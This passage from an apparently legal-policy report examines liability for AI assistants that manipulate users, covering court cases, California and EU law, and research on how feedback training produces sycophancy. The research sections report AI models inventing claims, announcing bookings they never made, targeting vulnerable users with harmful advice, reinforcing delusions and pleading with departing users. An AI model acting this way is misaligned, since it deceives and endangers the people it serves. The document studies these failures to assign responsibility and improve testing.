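Fraud requires a false statement that the speaker knew to be false or made recklessly, intending someone to rely on it. The defense that a behavior was an unplanned effect of training is strongest against a fraud claim, because a company has not knowingly lied if its model produces a false statement that nobody there knew about.

Plaintiffs can largely avoid having to prove how the behaviour began by suing over what the company itself said or concealed. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge allowed a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the risks of its platforms, and the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 mainly allege that it made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Such a case depends mainly on what the company knew when it called the product safe.

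Punitive damages are added to the plaintiff's compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them only for "malice, oppression, or fraud", which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes intent to injure and also despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted in that way or approved the conduct.

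Showing that the behaviour was unplanned therefore rules out only the wish to injure. The man in the example could still win punitive damages if he proved that an executive had read reports that the assistant was confirming delusions, understood the danger and left the assistant running.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and Google

The first social media addiction case to reach a jury shows how these rules apply to a product built to hold attention. The plaintiff, K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of the trial, said that Instagram and YouTube had drawn her into compulsive use from the age of six and harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Thousands of similar cases are pending in the same coordinated proceeding, under Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court.

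Judge Kuhl held in 2023 that social media platforms are not "products" for purposes of product liability. K.G.M.'s case went ahead on negligence and negligent failure to warn, so the verdict is not a precedent for strict liability.

The companies relied mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for publishing what other people post. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains that K.G.M. argued that infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendations made the platforms unsafe by design. She did not blame any one post. Meta replied that infinite scroll had merely led her to content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), which sent the case to trial, Judge Kuhl held that a feature can create liability even if it works by driving someone to keep watching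 harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll itself harmed her, and Meta had not objected to that testimony. An earlier order had ruled out liability for certain features, which it listed as protected by Section 230.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), K.G.M. showed the jury internal documents in which executives discussed their products' addictive effects on children. She also presented evidence that the companies deliberately designed the products to hook young users. Internal documents like these can help a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company continued anyway.

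On 25 March 2026, the jury found that both companies were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. The jury had deliberated for more than 40 hours, according to Fortune (2026). MLex reports that the jury also found that the companies knew, or should reasonably have known, that the apps were or were likely to be dangerous to minors, and failed to warn adequately. The *Verdict Form* records that both companies acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

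Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports compensation of $3 million, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%. Punitive damages added $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the amount of compensation.

The verdict form did not require jurors to find that the companies set out to hurt children. It offered malice, oppression and fraud as alternatives, and malice includes conscious disregard. When Judge Kuhl upheld the verdict in June 2026, she based the punitive award against Meta on its "willful and conscious disregard" for young users' rights and safety. Her ruling also cited evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of their safety. Both passages appear in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media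 Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M. On this reading, a company can be liable for punitive damages for keeping a feature it knows to be dangerous, whatever the feature's original purpose.

The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July 2026, and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta argues that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Separately, a California appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports. Schools are in a different legal position from users, so that decision does not settle K.G.M.'s case.

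Meta has also agreed to settle a suit by the states over similar features. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced the proposal in August. If a court approves it, Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, set default time limits for minors and have an independent auditor.

### From feeds to generated text

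Much of K.G.M.'s case would carry over to an assistant. K.G.M. blamed recommendations, among other features, even though a recommendation system also learns from users' behaviour and nobody at the company picks each video. The jury could find negligence without deciding that anyone had chosen what she saw. The same reasoning would apply to a company that trains its assistant on return visits and does not check what the assistant learns.

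Design is harder to separate from content in chat assistants than in social media feeds. Infinite scroll works the same way whether the videos show kittens or eating disorders, and the court repeatedly told the K.G.M. jury not to consider content (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). When an assistant tells a man that his fears are justified, the harmful feature is the content. A jury that had to ignore the assistant's words could still consider age checks, session limits and notifications, but not flattery.

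Section 230 gives an assistant's maker less protection than it gives a platform, because it covers information that somebody else provides, and the company's own model wrote the assistant's reply. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one federal appeals court went further, holding that a platform's algorithmic selection of other people's videos is the platform's own expression. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) notes that appeals courts disagree about this. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. A company might still invoke the law for a character that a user wrote, at least for the user's part of it.

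### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American ruling on chatbots and product liability came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself, alleging that the company's chatbots had drawn him into harmful relationships and pushed him towards suicide. The company moved to dismiss the case, arguing first that the First Amendment rules out liability for harmful speech (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

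On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including strict liability for a defective design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that she rejected the company's categorical argument about software. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Hilbert reads the case as treating the entire chatbot as a product, which goes further than the ruling's wording. Under that wording, it is unclear whether a habit of flattering users is a defect in the app or an expression within it.

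Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires outrageous conduct that is intentional or reckless, so the company's state of mind matters much more than it does in strict liability.

On free speech, the judge wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", when a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The company could have raised the argument again later. In July 2025 she refused to let it appeal early, according to the National Law Review. Stan reports that Character.AI has since settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective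 and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Courts have largely not tested whether a conversational habit learned in training can be a design defect, and rulings from 2026 have added little. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to halt a federal suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the decision concerned the overlap with cases in state court, not whether ChatGPT was defective.

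### What defendants argue, and how courts have replied

Defendants' foreseeability arguments are strongest when the harm depended on one person's hidden plans. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is weaker when the injured person is a user from a group the company knows about, such as children or people with delusions. In K.G.M.'s case, the jury found that the companies should have foreseen the danger to minors in general, without finding that they had foreseen what would happen to her.

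Disputing causation is often the best defence. ABC News reports that Meta's spokesperson called teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and denied that anyone could trace it to one app. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, pointed out that K.G.M. had suffered harm before she joined TikTok, and Snap pointed to other documented causes. Judge Kuhl left these disputes to the jury because a cause can be a substantial factor without being the only one, and later use can make an existing illness worse. Chat logs could help a plaintiff prove causation because they record what the assistant said and when, but they cannot show what the user would have done without it.

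A company may also argue that the user misused the product, for example by ignoring its terms of service or tricking the model into breaking its rules. Misuse usually defeats a product-liability claim only if it was unforeseeable, though the user's own fault can reduce the damages. Terms of service offer a company limited protection. The social media companies argued that K.G.M. had never read theirs, so a warning would have made no difference. Judge Kuhl replied that K.G.M. was asking for large, prominent warnings, not more text in the terms. K.G.M.'s mother had learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

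Free speech is the hardest of these defences to assess. Meta said that K.G.M.'s claims challenged its choices about how to organize and present other people's speech. Judge Kuhl answered that features such as endless scrolling affect users "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". Snap cited a 2025 federal appeals court decision that treated a California rule on displaying "likes" as a regulation of content. Kuhl said that case was different because K.G.M. was complaining about notifications that manipulated how long she spent on the app, not about likes. Neither reply would settle whether the defence applies to a claim about flattery, because such a claim depends on the content of the words.

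A company that insists nobody chose its assistant's words has a much weaker claim that those words are its own speech. Hilbert, who traces every output to layers of human choices, cites a proposal by Austin and Levy that expression counts as speech only if the speaker knows what is being said. The company can still argue that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever composed it, and Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' rights in this way. That is probably the better argument, because it does not depend on anyone having intended the words. A plaintiff could answer that the suit targets the choice of a reward signal and not the opinions the model expressed, but a company that loses will still have to change what its assistant says.

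### California's AB 316

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the poisoned-food example, neither the company that trained the model nor a company that built an app on it could escape liability by arguing that the model was an independent wrongdoer.

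The law expressly preserves other defences. The company may still argue that the assistant did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. It may also raise any other affirmative defence, such as that the plaintiff sued too late. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the case.

AB 316 bars a company from arguing that the model, rather than the company, caused the harm. The company can still argue that no reasonable developer could have expected the model to behave as it did. Evidence about training will often support both arguments, so judges will have to decide which one the company is really making. The second argument succeeds only if the behaviour was hard to predict, and proving that no one asked for the behaviour is not enough to show that.

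### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. However, the new directive's preamble treats a substantial modification through a software update as a new release, so a major update to an existing assistant could bring it under the new rules.

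The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles for Europe the question that divided the Florida and Los Angeles judges. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to explicitly rejecting the defence that the behaviour emerged without being designed.

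Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The man who stopped eating would qualify, but not a user who merely felt guilty about leaving a companion app.

The directive also makes proof easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can obtain a presumption of defect or causation by showing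 that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

One defence, similar to "it emerged", lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect when the product was released or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A company that keeps updating its assistant usually keeps control of it. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company's own staff knew. A company could perhaps have used it for a wholly new kind of behaviour, but hardly for flattery, which researchers have studied for years. Member states may restrict the defence.

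## How manipulation arises without anyone planning it

Whether a company could have foreseen its assistant's manipulation depends on how the manipulation arose. The best-understood way is through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. People who compare answers may slightly prefer the one that agrees with the user. The reward model then learns to score agreement slightly higher, and training the assistant to maximize that score can turn the slight preference into a strong habit of agreeing.

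Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it feels kinder, even when they think the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, as users do when they click thumbs-up. Nobody has yet tested this conjecture.

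### From a slight preference to a habit

Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 62% of the time, its score ends up about half a point higher.

Training then moves the assistant towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it from straying too far from the model it started as. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, the result is

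πᵦ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to message x, πᵦ(y | x) is the probability after training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The strength of optimization is β, and a higher β means a weaker penalty. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β · r), which grows exponentially with the answer's score. It then divides by Z(x), the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

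Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70%. Agreement scores 1.0, correction scores 0.5, and β is 2. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by e², about 7.39, and the weight of correction by e, about 2.72. The new weights are 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22 for agreement and 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90 for correction, so the model now agrees 2.22 / 4.12, or about 54%, of the time. At β = 4 it would agree 76% of the time. If the two scores were swapped, training at β = 2 would reduce agreement to about 14%.

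Real scores vary from answer to answer, and the general rule therefore uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Let g(x, y) measure how much of some trait an answer has. Training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(β · r)) ÷ Z(x)

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when answers with more of it tend to have a larger exponential weight. Nobody at the company has to want the trait or even have a name for it.

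For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreement with the false belief, the change in its share is

p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z(x)

where p is the trait's share at the start, m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among answers that have it, and m₀ is the average among the rest. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. In the example, 0.30 × 0.70 × (7.39 − 2.72) ÷ 4.12 comes to 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

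Because of the factor p · (1 − p), one round of training barely changes a model that hardly ever agrees with false beliefs. With the same scores and β = 2, its rate of agreement would rise from 1% to only 2.7%. But companies train models repeatedly, and after five such rounds, each starting from the result of the last, the rate would be 60%.

Training can make agreement with the user rarer even if raters usually prefer it. The learned score depends on how lopsided their choices are, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons but has a lower average score than correction, so very gentle training would make it rarer. Stronger training would make it more common, because weighting answers exponentially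 by score favours the highest-scoring ones, and those agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user pushes for a particular answer or doubts the model's. They had models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

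So the reward favoured correction on most questions. The three reward models were small, and companies often use much larger private ones. The researchers got the two kinds of answer by giving the model different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. The formula assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization. It is a good guide to the direction a reward pushes a model, but a poor one to how far a commercial assistant will move.

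### Who does the rating

Human ratings also lean towards agreement, though weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, graded three public collections of ratings. Raters more often preferred the more validating answer, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though the user often deserved the validation.

The averages hide a large difference between the collections. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured validation by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values, raters disfavoured it by 2.3 points. The two collections contain different conversations, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap. Still, whether human feedback rewards flattery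 seems to depend partly on a company's choice of whom to ask and what to ask them.

A company can also have a language model do the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values likely to make such a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that stressed them. It agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than a model trained using instructions that downplayed those values. A company that asks for supportiveness has not asked for agreement with false beliefs, so this behaviour is metric-driven even though it began with a written instruction.

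### Training on users' reactions

Companies can collect feedback from users' clicks for free, and OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal to ChatGPT's training in 2025. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated less likely, then repeated the process with the new model.

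The researchers built four settings. In the first, users described harmful urges and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. In the second, users wanted to book something and disliked hearing about errors, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, and those who went ahead were happier for the rest of the conversation. In the fourth, users asked political questions and liked hearing their own views.

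Harmful behaviour became common in all four settings within a few rounds. The assistant told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It also announced bookings it had not made and encouraged a transplant patient to skip the drug that prevents organ rejection.

Most real users would not reward advice like this, so the researchers next had only 2% of the users with harmful urges reward it. The model could see notes on each user's history and character. It learned to behave well with the other 98% and give harmful replies only to the few who rewarded them. In one test, it received the same message twice from a fictional man who had shouted at his assistant chef and his wife. The model offered to help him look for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his wife needed to be more submissive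 when they described him as gullible.

The obvious safeguards worked badly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which had often missed the problem anyway. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about reservations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by warning one film-goer that subtitles are tiring.

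The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harmful replies, so we can't use it to estimate how often a commercial product would become manipulative in the same way. But it shows that training on thumbs-up clicks can produce manipulation aimed at the most vulnerable users, even when the model has had safety training and nobody asked for manipulation.

Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One of them was Chai, whose researchers in March 2023 described training chatbots for engagement. This is suggestive, but Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that De Freitas and colleagues found using them. An investigator who knows that a company trains for engagement cannot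 infer from that alone which tactics its assistant has learned.

### Competing for customers, votes and belief

Similar effects appear when training rewards success with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the preferred versions. They had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

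The table gives the results for the more successful of two training methods, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. "False content" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales setting and disinformation in the other two.

| Setting | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
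| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five cases out of six, though it mostly stayed rare. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful even though they won almost no extra customers. The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic picture by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but those two figures come from different models.

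One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. A seller who published it could be liable for deception under section 5 whatever anyone intended. The instruction to stay truthful would be good evidence that nobody had asked for the lie, but it would not show that the company had taken care over what it rewarded. El and Zou also had real people compare Llama's pitches, and these people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated customers.

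Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, chose a setting where invented claims are easier to count. They used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

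With a stubborn juror, whose belief started at 10%, training increased the rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. It also increased the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. The models distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Although trained only on trials, they also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice.

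Honest tactics could also work. Logical argument was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were fabrication and coercion. The reward did not depend on which of these tactics was used, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find.

The models were not always lying in the ordinary sense. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether their invented claims were facts about the case, they answered yes more often the longer they had trained. A model that no longer distinguishes its inventions from facts probably does not intend to deceive. The company's position is the same whether or not the model intends to deceive, because the company chose to reward belief rather than accuracy.

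Wei and colleagues also compared safeguards. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use slightly at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Some models correctly reasoned about which tactics the prompt ruled out, then used them anyway. The effect of fine-tuning on honest examples beforehand also faded. Training the models to recognize fabrications made them almost perfect at recognizing them but did not make their arguments more honest.

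Changing the reward worked better. The researchers kept the list of tactics in the prompt and deducted 0.3 points for each forbidden tactic the model used. This cut the number of such tactics per trial by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Adding honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 72% and 61%. The models still became more persuasive, but less so than without the penalty, so a company competing for users would give up some persuasiveness by choosing the safer design. The same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the tactics afterwards, so some manipulation may have survived in forms it does not detect.

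### Imitation

An assistant can also learn manipulation from its training text, before anyone rewards it for anything. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, which have public versions from each stage. It tested whether the models abandon correct answers under pressure, side with the user's opinions, and validate people too readily when giving advice.

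After pretraining alone, the models sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Fine-tuning on sample conversations raised sycophancy scores for opinions and advice in all three models. Tülu 3's score for advice, for example, rose from 47.5% to 74.5%. But fine-tuning lowered the rate at which models gave up correct answers. Preference training, to which most earlier papers attribute sycophancy, then raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

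These results are compatible with the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, in which the covariance can be positive or negative, but they mean we can't safely assume that a flattering assistant learned to flatter from raters. However, the models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on collected comparisons. The results are much weaker evidence about a company that trains on its own users' clicks or return visits.

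Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do. That is fair, but the sycophancy is instructed behaviour only if somebody read the flattering examples and approved them. If nobody did, the developer's fault depends on whether it could reasonably have expected the model to copy the examples. A developer that tested its own model after each training stage, as Yang and colleagues did with other people's models, would soon have found that it was copying them.

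A new product feature can make an assistant more agreeable without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's message, much as a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points.

### Selection

Even if an assistant's training has nothing to do with return visits, a company may end up with one that pleads with users not to leave if it tests several versions and releases the one that users return to most. Suppose that 30% of candidate versions plead, and that a version that pleads always gets more return visits than one that doesn't. If the company builds only one version, there is a 30% chance that it pleads. If the company builds four and releases the one with the most return visits, the chance rises to 76%, because the probability that none of the four pleads is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

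Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for a system that writes N answers and delivers the one with the highest score. The average level of a trait changes by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. If the trait is more common among high-scoring answers, selection makes it more common in what users see, and a larger N puts more weight on the very top scores. Applying this to versions of a product is an extrapolation, since real tests are noisy and companies weigh other results as well.

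De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye experiment suggests what such a test would favour. The hook about having one more thing to say drew many more further messages than a neutral farewell. A company that compared the two versions by messages sent would release the hook, perhaps without anyone reading the farewells. An investigator who looked only at the system prompt and the reward signals would find nothing wrong. The behaviour would still be metric-driven, because it resulted from the measure the company chose for comparing versions.

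### What a company could have expected, and since when

The researchers who ran these experiments could not have predicted the remark about subtitles, but they expected training on approval to produce something like it and designed their experiments to look for it. An assistant's behaviour may have been foreseeable even if the company's lawyers call it emergent and are right that nobody planned it. Negligence requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, so an investigator needs to know when each kind of risk became public. Williams and colleagues cite several of the early warnings below.

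- **Influencing the source of the score.** In September 2020 Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described hidden incentives for learning systems to change the data they receive, which can include the behaviour of their users.
- **Echoing users' opinions.** Perez and colleagues reported this in language models in December 2022, with some evidence that RLHF contributes to it.
- **Deception and manipulation learned from feedback.** Jacob Steinhardt warned of emergent deception in February 2023. Carroll and colleagues followed in March with their paper on manipulation, which also covers imitation of human text.
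- **Rewards for flattery.** In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that both people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.
- **Targeting of susceptible users.** Williams and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation in their 2025 paper, along with the failure of some obvious safeguards.
- **Selection for clinging.** De Freitas and colleagues published their figures on farewells in August 2025. The theorem about picking the best of several answers dates from 2026.
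- **Falsehood as a by-product of competition and persuasion.** El and Zou's paper appeared in October 2025, and Wei and colleagues' in October 2026.

Each risk was public by these dates at the latest, and people inside a company may have known earlier. A small developer in 2021, however, could reasonably have missed an abstract paper about learning systems. By the end of 2023, a company that trained chat assistants on approval had little excuse for not knowing that flattery was a likely result. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode".

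A defendant could cite the more recent findings to argue that a careful company might have expected its own training to do no harm. Preference training raised sycophancy in fewer than half of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, and the ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied favoured validation only weakly. This is a reasonable argument about the size of the risk, but a weaker excuse for not checking, because a company can measure whether its reward favours agreement before training on it. The argument also doesn't help a company whose reward came from users' clicks or return visits, which neither study examined.

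A particular tactic is much harder to foresee than the general kind of behaviour, especially when it results from an attempt to prevent another tactic. The first developer to filter out lies about bookings and get discouraging remarks about subtitles could reasonably have been surprised. Now that Williams and colleagues have published their paper, a developer that got the same result would have to explain why it did not check for such remarks.

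## What testing from outside can show

Anyone with an account can test a chat assistant, even if the company refuses to answer questions. A good test can show whether the assistant manipulates people, how often, and with what effect. Where legality depends on a practice's effects, this evidence may make up most of the case. Testing rarely shows why the assistant behaves that way, because a written instruction and a badly chosen training score can produce the same reply.

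### How to run a test

The auditor first defines the behaviour precisely enough that two people would classify the same replies the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in assistants, defines "engagement hooks" as tactics that prolong the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. Its examples include cliffhangers and making users feel guilty for being away, and it has a note on users who asked for a companion. It also counts "I'm always here for you", which many people would call ordinary kindness. An auditor who borrows such a list should report results for each item separately, so that readers who reject an item can exclude it.

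The test conversations need moments when the behaviour could appear and similar moments when it should not, such as a goodbye and a change of subject at the same point in the chat. Auditors often have another model play the user, which makes long conversations affordable but also makes each one different. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) fixed what the simulated user had to attempt at certain turns and let it improvise the rest. Repeated conversations differed in which of the planned aims they covered 18.9% of the time without these fixed points and 6.1% of the time with them.

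Auditors also need to repeat each conversation, because an assistant can answer the same message differently each time. If an assistant pleads in 1% of conversations, an auditor needs 299 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it plead at least once. To tell a version that pleads 20% of the time from one that pleads 10% of the time, an auditor needs about 200 conversations with each, and the test will still miss the difference one time in five.

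Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send messages to the model without going through the app. This is inexpensive, but most people use the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app, and the API's answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. Adding publicly circulated system prompts did not reliably close the gap.

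The difference between the API and the app can be much larger for manipulation. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5 about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, but GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app. An auditor therefore cannot apply a standard correction to API results to estimate how the app behaves.

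Wang and colleagues' procedure is a good example of how to test an app. They opened new accounts on the same subscription, turned off memory, started a fresh chat for every question and asked each question five times. They sent matching prompts to the app and the API within seconds of each other, in case the company updated the model in between. They still could not rule out that the company was sending some accounts to a different model or including them in an A/B test.

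People should score at least a sample of the replies without knowing which product wrote them. A model can score the rest if it agrees with people often enough. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Human scores are imperfect too. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41 for individual behaviours, and each grader agreed better with the model judge than with the other grader.

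The auditor should keep every conversation in full, including the harmless ones, along with the time, app version, account settings and any character description, because it may be impossible to repeat the test later. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

### Benchmarks of dark patterns

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt to count dark patterns across many language models. They sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three models judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies contained a dark pattern, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

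Ordinary users would encounter dark patterns at a much lower rate, because the researchers wrote the prompts to elicit them. The "user retention" prompts are written as lonely people asking the model to be their friend. The judges looked for attempts to foster friendship, which models made 77% of the time. None of these prompts tests what happens when a user wants to leave.

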